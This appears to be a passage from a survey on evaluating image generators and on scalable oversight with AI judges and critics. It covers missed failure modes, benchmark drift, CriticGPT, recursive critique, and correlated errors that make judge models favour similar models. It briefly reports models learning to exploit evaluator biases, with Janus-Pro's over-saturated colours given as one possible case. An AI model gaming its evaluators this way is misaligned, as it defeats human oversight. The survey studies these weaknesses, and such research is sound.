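If discovery follows this curve, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures, and going from 17 modes to 34 takes about 10,000 times as many. But Arbuzov and colleagues also consider a power law, in which the number of modes found grows roughly with the square root of the number of failures. Doubling the number of modes would then take only four times as many failures. The number of failures needed to find the remaining modes depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured, even for language models.

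### What 120 prompts can miss

APT draws 120 prompts from its evaluation set for each diagnosis. If a failure mode affects 1% of the prompts in the set, the chance of drawing none of them is $0.99^{120}\approx30\%$, and the chance of drawing exactly one is $120\times0.01\times0.99^{119}\approx36\%$. The chance of drawing fewer than two is therefore about two-thirds, and a single failure can't show a pattern. If the generator fails on only half of the affected prompts, the chance of seeing no failure rises to 55%.

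Repeated rounds solve this problem. Over 20 rounds, APT draws 2,400 prompts, about 24 of which would be affected. The chance that at least one round contains two or more of them is above 99.9%. Combining the reports would make the pattern even clearer, but APT writes each round's training prompts from that round's report alone.

Further rounds won't reveal a failure mode if the evaluation set contains no prompts relevant to it. APT's weaker results with GenEval's narrow prompts suggest how much the choice of set can matter.

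If a failure affects a share $p$ of the images, examining about $3/p$ images gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 images for a failure that affects 1% of images, and three million for a failure that affects one in a million.

### Failures that users find first

A deployed model produces far more outputs than any test can check. Suppose a failure appears in one of 100,000 images. A test of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that makes ten million images a day would produce about 100 examples of the failure daily.

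In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) address this problem in language models. Their program starts from a short description of an unwanted behaviour and steers the search towards it, while trying to keep the tested model's replies to ones it could plausibly give unaided. They tested it on four small open models and eight behaviours. In 30 of the 32 combinations, it drew out the behaviour more strongly than the existing program it builds on.

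The older program eventually reached the same level but needed many more samples, so steering found the failure with less computing, though more sampling would also have found it. Steering doesn't replace a search for unknown failures, because someone has to describe the behaviour first. It also can't show how often users would meet the failure, because it makes the failure more common.

The examples can still be more useful than a rate because, as Skapars and Manino point out, developers can inspect them to find the cause or train on them to remove the behaviour. A developer could use a similar search to collect cases of a generator giving people a third arm, but only if they already suspected that this occasionally happens.

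### The chance that the next failure is new

Failures that occurred only once contain information about those that haven't occurred yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses them to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

$$\hat U=\frac{s}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations.

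Suppose an analyser finds 200 failures in 1,000 images, at most one per image, and sorts them into 25 failure modes, 8 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is $8/200=4\%$, because any one of the 200 failures would be new relative to the other 199 only if its mode occurred once, which is true of 8 of them. Dividing by the 25 modes, which gives 32%, would be wrong. Dividing by the 1,000 images is valid but estimates the chance that the next image shows a new failure mode, which is 0.8%.

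A small chance of something new doesn't mean that few modes are missing. The Chao estimate puts the number of unseen modes at

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of modes seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice. If four modes occurred twice, this gives $64/8=8$ unseen modes, so the analysis has found 25 of 33, or 76%. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the method to catalogues of Gregorian chant, warns that it gives a minimum for what is missing, so the coverage calculated from it is a maximum. In this example, at least a quarter of the modes could be missing even though they cause only about 4% of failures.

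*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the Good–Turing estimate for deciding when to release software. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 observations, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true probability averaged 7.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of individual samples, so a developer who relied on a single test could easily underestimate the risk.

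Checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping once it looks low adds another error, because the developer may stop at a lucky moment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks it. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that fewer than 1% of outputs contain a new kind of failure. Each output without one multiplies the stake by 1.01, and each output with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the chance of a new kind of failure had been 1% or more throughout, the stake would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After about 300 outputs in a row without a new kind of failure, the stake reaches 20, and the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen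 below 1%. The full method combines many sizes of bet and many starting points, so that failures found early in testing don't ruin the result.

These methods deal with the shortage of samples but assume that the rest of the analysis works. If a judge never detects melted handles, they add nothing to $s$. If a taxonomy has only two broad categories, both soon occur more than once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if existing fixes wouldn't prevent it, which doesn't require a fixed taxonomy. They also extend their method to cover both test inputs that differ from those in real use and cheap, imperfect judges, but the developer still needs some correct labels.

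### Comparing two analysers

Another estimate uses the overlap between two analysers. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention its use with software inspectors. Suppose analyser A finds 40 failure modes, analyser B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. A has found two-thirds of B's modes. If the two work independently, A has probably found about two-thirds of all the modes, so the estimated total is

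$$\frac{40\times30}{20}=60.$$

Together they have found $40+30-20=50$ modes, which leaves about 10 that both missed.

The estimate is too low if the analysers have the same blind spots. Suppose the generator has 100 failure modes, and 40 of them are visual defects that neither analyser can detect. The overlap reflects only the other 60, so the estimate is still 60. Partial blind spots have a similar effect. If each analyser finds 90% of 40 easy modes and 10% of 60 hard ones, each finds 42, and they would share about 33 by chance. The estimate is then $42\times42/33\approx53$, when the true total is 100. Two VLMs are likely to have this problem, since the VLMs in Bhatnagar's study tended to pass the same wrong images.

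The estimate can also be too high. If the analysers describe five of the 20 shared modes so differently that nobody notices the match, the measured overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. Modes that one analyser invented also raise the estimate, because they add to its list but not to the overlap. Comparing a VLM with a person makes shared blind spots less likely, but someone still has to match their descriptions.

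### What people found in open-ended tasks

For ImagenWorld, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues asked people to examine images from a much wider range of tasks than most benchmarks use. The tasks involve making or editing an image, with or without reference images, and cover six subjects: artworks, photorealistic images, information graphics, textual graphics, computer graphics and screenshots. Each of the 36 combinations of task and subject has 100 examples. The researchers tested 14 models, only four of which could perform all the tasks.

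Three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how good it looked, how much sense its contents made together, and how free it was of visual flaws. For any score below 5, they had to identify a reason by marking faulty objects and regions or describing the problem in their own words.

Ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.78 for artworks and photorealistic images and about 0.55 for screenshots and information graphics. The errors included pie charts whose percentages didn't add up to 100, receipts whose totals didn't match the items, and legends that didn't match the data. A prompt for a pie chart rarely states that the percentages must add up to 100, so a rubric based only on the prompt could easily omit that check.

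Editing produced other kinds of failure. Some models returned the original image unchanged, while others ignored it and drew a new one. The editing models OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit drew a completely new image in about 17% of cases, compared with 0.6% for IC-Edit. A test of text-to-image generation alone can't reveal either failure, because it involves no original image.

A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the images on the same four criteria. The table compares its ratings with human ones, using rank correlations.

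| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between VLM and people | VLM's average rating minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Looks | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherent content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Visual flaws | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The VLM agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other on everything except visual flaws, where it agreed less well and was too lenient. The researchers consider people indispensable for tagging specific errors, but the experiment supports this only indirectly because the VLM had to give ratings, not list errors.

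The human labels also depended partly on the VLM. Gemini first listed the objects each image should contain, and annotators then ticked the ones with problems. They could add other problems by hand, but that took more effort, so the labels may underrepresent errors that weren't on the list.

The VLM agreed least with people on images from the best generator, GPT-Image-1. For text-to-image prompts, the correlation between the VLM and people was 0.39 on GPT-Image-1's images and 0.76 on Qwen-Image's. The low correlation is probably partly because nearly all of GPT-Image-1's images got high ratings, which left only small differences to rank.

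### When a test falls behind the generators

An automatic test can also become less accurate while its prompts and its judge stay the same. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*. They collected 23,226 human judgements of images that eight generators made from the original GenEval prompts, and compared them with the results from GenEval's object detector and colour classifier. The table gives the percentage of each generator's images that passed, for seven of the eight generators.

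| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores on the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low on Gemini. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and BAGEL, although people ranked Gemini first. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs around them. When BAGEL drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and failed the image.

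These errors seriously distort a diagnosis. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's images, while people failed only 6.9%. Even if GenEval caught every image that people rejected, about 72% of its failures would be false alarms. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar result for another image-generation system. Of 227 images that GenEval failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct, though this check relied on a model rather than people. In *SANEval* (2026), GenEval's scores had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.03), and SANEval's own method reached only 0.22.

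Drift also weakens the evidence for APT, because GenEval was its main check that didn't use a VLM. APT raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 66 to 75, but in the study by Kamath and colleagues, people accepted 73% of images from FLUX.1-dev without APT. Some of the gain could therefore come from images that GenEval's detector recognises more easily.

The original prompts had also become too easy to expose many of the models' failures. With longer rewrites of these prompts, people accepted about 95% or more of the images from FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten elements, such as an object, a number or a relation. On these, people judged 84.4% of the elements in Gemini's images correct, but judged every element correct in only 31.0% of the images.

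To score the new prompts automatically, Kamath and colleagues ask a VLM a separate question about each element and combine the probabilities that it gives to the correct answers. For a score of the whole image, they use the geometric mean,

$$S=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N},$$

where $P(a_i)$ is the probability of the correct answer for element $i$, and $N$ is the number of elements. This method, Soft-TIFA, separated correct images from incorrect ones better than a single question about the whole prompt did. But its scores aren't pass rates. If a VLM gives four elements a probability of 0.95 and a clearly wrong one 0.2, the image scores about 0.70, although a person would fail it. Gemini's average score was 44.6, compared with the 31.0% of images that people accepted.

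Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't prevent drift either. Kamath and colleagues tested three VLMs released between August 2024 and September 2025. Asked a single question about the whole prompt, each VLM agreed well with people on images from generators older than the VLM and less well on images from newer ones. Asking separate questions reduced the decline, but they warn it could return as generators change further. A developer who keeps the same judge for years therefore needs new human labels for each generation of image generators.

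## Does this amount to scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight addresses a problem that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*: how people can give effective feedback on tasks that are difficult for them to evaluate. They had a second model help the human evaluator. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI oversight" for setups in which language models score the outputs or label the training data themselves.

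When a VLM flags a sixth finger in a generated image and a person confirms it, the VLM is helping that person oversee the generator. But if the same VLM's verdicts go straight into the reward, as in APT, people oversee the training only to the extent that they check the VLM.

### The argument that it does

A developer can supervise a generator without looking at most of its images. People decide which skills matter and what counts as a failure, and models make the thousands of individual judgements. People then read a short diagnosis and check a sample of those judgements. FineGRAIN's categories, for example, reduce 750 images from one generator to 27 pass rates.

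This saves effort only if checking the analyser's work is easier than doing it. Saunders and colleagues call this the key assumption behind AI assistance, and give the example that confirming a reported bug in a program is easier than finding one. The same is true of reported errors in images. If a VLM reports a melted handle on the leftmost cup, a person can check the report in seconds, which makes false alarms easy to catch. But when a VLM reports no errors, a person who wants to confirm that has to look for every possible error, so catching missed errors takes as much work as it would without the VLM.

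AI safety researchers value this kind of help for more than the labour it saves. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the team behind the 2022 study, calls AI help in noticing subtle problems "a critical step in the most realistic current plans" for aligning powerful systems.

### What people found with a critic's help

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to write critiques, each of which names a flaw in a summary. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Human labellers found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques than when they didn't. The critiques helped them find more flaws in summaries written by models, in summaries written by people, and in summaries that people had written to mislead.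 In the misleading summaries, labellers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

Most of the flaws these labellers reported came directly from the model. They took about as many from it as labellers without help found in total. So if labellers without help found 10 flaws, those with help would have found about 15, with 10 from the model and only 5 of their own. They would presumably have noticed some of the model's 10 anyway, but the help may have replaced some of their own searching. If so, people could be more likely to overlook flaws missing from the model's output.

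Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but found no clear sign that models' ability to state a flaw was catching up with their ability to tell flawed answers from good ones. They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. If the same is true of an image analyser, a low score could reflect an error that the written explanation omits.

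McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code at OpenAI. They trained a critic called CriticGPT as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. As OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught a bug that they had inserted themselves.
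3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT, and even ordinary ChatGPT, caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they didn't know some of the software libraries. They add that some people could surely beat the models. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless.

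But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and a second experiment tested whether people could remove them. Reviewers started from a form that already contained the critic's comments. They often deleted some of these, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and contained fewer invented ones. People helped mostly by removing false alarms and did little to find bugs the critic had missed, as one would expect if missed errors take more effort to catch.

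The number of false alarms also depends on a setting. CriticGPT wrote many candidate critiques for each program and returned the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of problems highlighted}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. A developer who has a VLM list defects in images faces the same choice, and the right setting depends on how the list is used. A long list does little harm if a person reviews it, because they can cross out false alarms, but if the list is used to compute a reward, every false alarm lowers the score of a correct image.

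### Critiques of critiques

If people can't check a critique either, someone else could critique it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this first with people alone. Two people answered a multiple-choice question. A critic compared the two answers and gave their own answer, a second-order critic did the same with two critiques, and a third-order critic did the same with two second-order critiques. On 64 mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy was 66% for the first answers, 83% for critiques, 91% for second-order critiques and 94% for third-order critiques.

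Much of this improvement came from having more people work on each question. A second-order critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five answers. A majority vote among five answers was right 82% of the time, and a vote among critiques that took the same total effort was right 87% of the time. Second-order critiques beat the vote among critiques by 4 points. On the other four kinds of question, the advantage was between 0 and 3 points, and one question out of 64 is worth 1.6 points.

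The researchers then had AI models write the answers and critiques for questions that the models answered better than the people did. The table gives the percentage of questions that people got right at each stage.

| Questions and model | No AI help | Comparing AI answers | Comparing AI critiques | Comparing AI second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
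| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People did much better when they could see AI answers, but they were only 2 to 7 points more accurate than the answers they were comparing. This is still encouraging, because people who couldn't solve most of the questions on their own did slightly better than a model that could. The last stage lowered accuracy in three of the four rows, so extra layers of critique don't reliably help.

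Critiques helped even less when no humans were involved. In most tests, the models' critiques struggled to improve on their first answers. When both first answers were wrong, a critic based on Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 14% of the time, and one based on Qwen2.5-14B 1% of the time. Another layer of checking adds little if the layers below contain the same mistake.

### When models make the same mistakes

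Goel and colleagues measured how often language models share mistakes. Simply counting agreements is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would have:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

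The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, whether right or wrong. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $m$ is the number of options per question. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

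Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, so that $c_{\text{exp}}=0.64+0.04/3\approx0.65$. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. If they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 10, they agree on 78 questions, and $\kappa_p\approx0.37$. If they give different wrong answers on all 10, they agree on only 70, and $\kappa_p\approx0.13$.

Nine language models then judged the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other and also deserve higher scores. After a correction for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller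 relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

A developer can't easily avoid this bias by waiting for better judges. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one set of questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%.

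Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This model, the judge, then marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake itself, and marks a right answer as wrong if it got the question wrong. In an invented example, a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly would have the wrong key for the other 20.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
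| Right, and the judge is right | 55 | 78 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 9 | 5 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 83 |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, so the gap between their scores shrinks from 30 points to 19. Kim and colleagues found that real judge models also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

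Both studies tested language models on questions with fixed answers, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to images. A VLM that counts cups compares its count with the prompt, so the check doesn't require it to agree with the generator. Some overlap between the two models is still plausible, because they may have learned from similar captioned pictures. The closest evidence from images is about two judges rather than a judge and a generator. In Bhatnagar's study, a VLM wrongly passed more of the faulty images that another VLM had picked.

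### What a check of 200 verdicts can establish

People can measure a judge's mistakes, shared or not, by checking some of its verdicts themselves. Suppose a developer checks 200 verdicts, chosen at random, and finds that 20% are wrong. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}\approx0.055,$$

so the judge's overall error rate is probably within about 6 points of 20%. An afternoon's work is enough for this.

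A diagnosis needs an error rate for each category, though, and the same 200 verdicts spread over 27 failure modes leave only about 7 for each. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time on one category, there is a 21% chance that all 7 verdicts are right ($0.8^7$) and the judge looks flawless there. Estimating each category's error rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 62 verdicts per category, or 1,700 in total. At half a minute each, that would take about 14 hours.

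Estimating how many errors the judge misses takes a still larger sample. In the earlier example, a judge passes 835 of 1,000 images and misses 25 of the 100 faulty ones, but the developer doesn't know how many it missed. If the developer checks every flagged image and 100 of the passed ones, they should find about three missed errors. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%, or between 5 and 71 faulty images among the 835. The judge could be catching anywhere from 51% to 94% of the faulty images.

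The sample is also less informative if people see the VLM's verdict first. Code reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own, and McAleese and colleagues warn that bugs invented by the model could mislead people into mistakes they would not otherwise make. People can avoid this problem by judging the image before they read the verdict, but they lose the time that the VLM's hints would have saved.

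One sample won't work for every generator either. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, because the bias depends on both the judge and the model. The developer would have to repeat the check as a generator's images change during training.

### Where images stop being easy to check

Images are an easy case for oversight because an ordinary person can settle most disputes about them. Anyone can see at a glance that an image contains four cups, whereas professional reviewers spent 50 minutes on a program and still missed bugs. When errors are this easy to see, the only limit on human checking is time.

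This advantage disappears for some kinds of image. People disagree about counts once a picture contains dozens of objects. Checking a pie chart means adding up its percentages, and checking an anatomical drawing or a sign in Thai takes knowledge that most annotators don't have. As people use generators for more diagrams, documents and interfaces, more of the errors will be hard for annotators to check.

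Other failures aren't visible in any single image. If the prompt is "a clock on a kitchen wall", a picture of a clock at ten past ten is correct. The failure only becomes visible when someone looks at fifty of these pictures together and sees that every clock shows the same time. The loss of variety after APT's training was a failure of this kind. A person can spot such patterns easily enough by comparing many images, but not by checking verdicts one at a time.

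People's preferences can also mislead. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model may learn to produce answers that look good to an evaluator but have systematic flaws that exploit human biases. The over-saturated colours that Janus-Pro learned from a preference score may be an example.

### Judging research designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) studied a much harder case, in which even experts need time to find the error. Language models reconstructed descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers, typically about 1,050 words long. They then changed about 2% of the text to introduce one flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than its rival or letting test data influence the training. The tested model read both versions and judged which was sounder, then repeated this with the order reversed.

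Claude Opus 5 chose correctly with the versions shown in either order for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The older Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its answer often depended on which version came first.

In practice, there is no sound version to compare against. When the models scored each description on its own, from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs (ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%). All the tested models did 4 to 19 points worse this way than in single comparisons. VLMs judging subtly damaged pictures also missed more of the damage when they scored one image at a time.

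The models often identified the flaw but excused it. In one response, a model preferred a flawed design because its description disclosed an information leak, which the model considered better than leaving the procedure unspecified. On a harder subset of the pairs, the models chose correctly more often when told that one version had a flaw, and more often still when told the flaw's category. This partly supports asking an image judge narrow questions instead of whether the picture is good.

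The exact scores call for some caution. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models solved easily, which makes the test harder than an ordinary sample of flawed designs. Reviewers with graduate training checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and serious enough to matter. In most of the pairs they didn't accept, the reviewers agreed that the experiment had changed but not that it was clearly worse. But real proposals can have several flaws at once, so the researchers consider the scores optimistic for real oversight.

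People who use an analyser on image generators also have to make judgements of this kind. APT's evaluation has no run without the diagnosis, so Ebadian and colleagues would call its comparison confounded. This is the most common flaw in their benchmark. Looking at the images would not reveal it, and users can't rely on current models to point it out.

### Which conditions the published systems meet

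Oversight with AI help has to meet three conditions, or the generator and the judge are checked only against each other. Something other than the reward has to evaluate the results, people have to judge some of the images, and people have to decide what counts as a failure. The table compares FineGRAIN, the Qwen team's training of Qwen-Image-2.0, and APT.

| | FineGRAIN | Qwen-Image-2.0 | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
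| Evaluation independent of the reward | no training, so no reward | yes, by people | partly, by GenEval's object detector |
| People judged the images | yes, all 3,750 | yes, in anonymous comparisons | no, automatic benchmarks only |
| People decided what counts as a failure | yes, with 27 failure modes | yes, with three scores, including one for portraits | partly: people set the kinds of criteria, and a model wrote each rubric |

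FineGRAIN meets the conditions most fully, but on a small test that people could still grade by hand. The Qwen team kept people in charge of the goals and the final comparison, but that comparison shows only which images people preferred overall, not whether the VLMs scored hands or lettering correctly. APT comes closest to what Goel and colleagues call AI oversight, because it uses no human judgements of images after it starts.

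The conditions differ in how much work they would add to APT. A person could read the instructions for its rubrics in a few minutes and notice that they never mention deformed hands. Checking enough verdicts to estimate the judge's error rate in each category would take hours or days, and someone would have to repeat some of that work as the generator changed. An independent judge is the hardest condition to guarantee, because a VLM from another company may still make many of the same mistakes, and only human labels can show whether it does.
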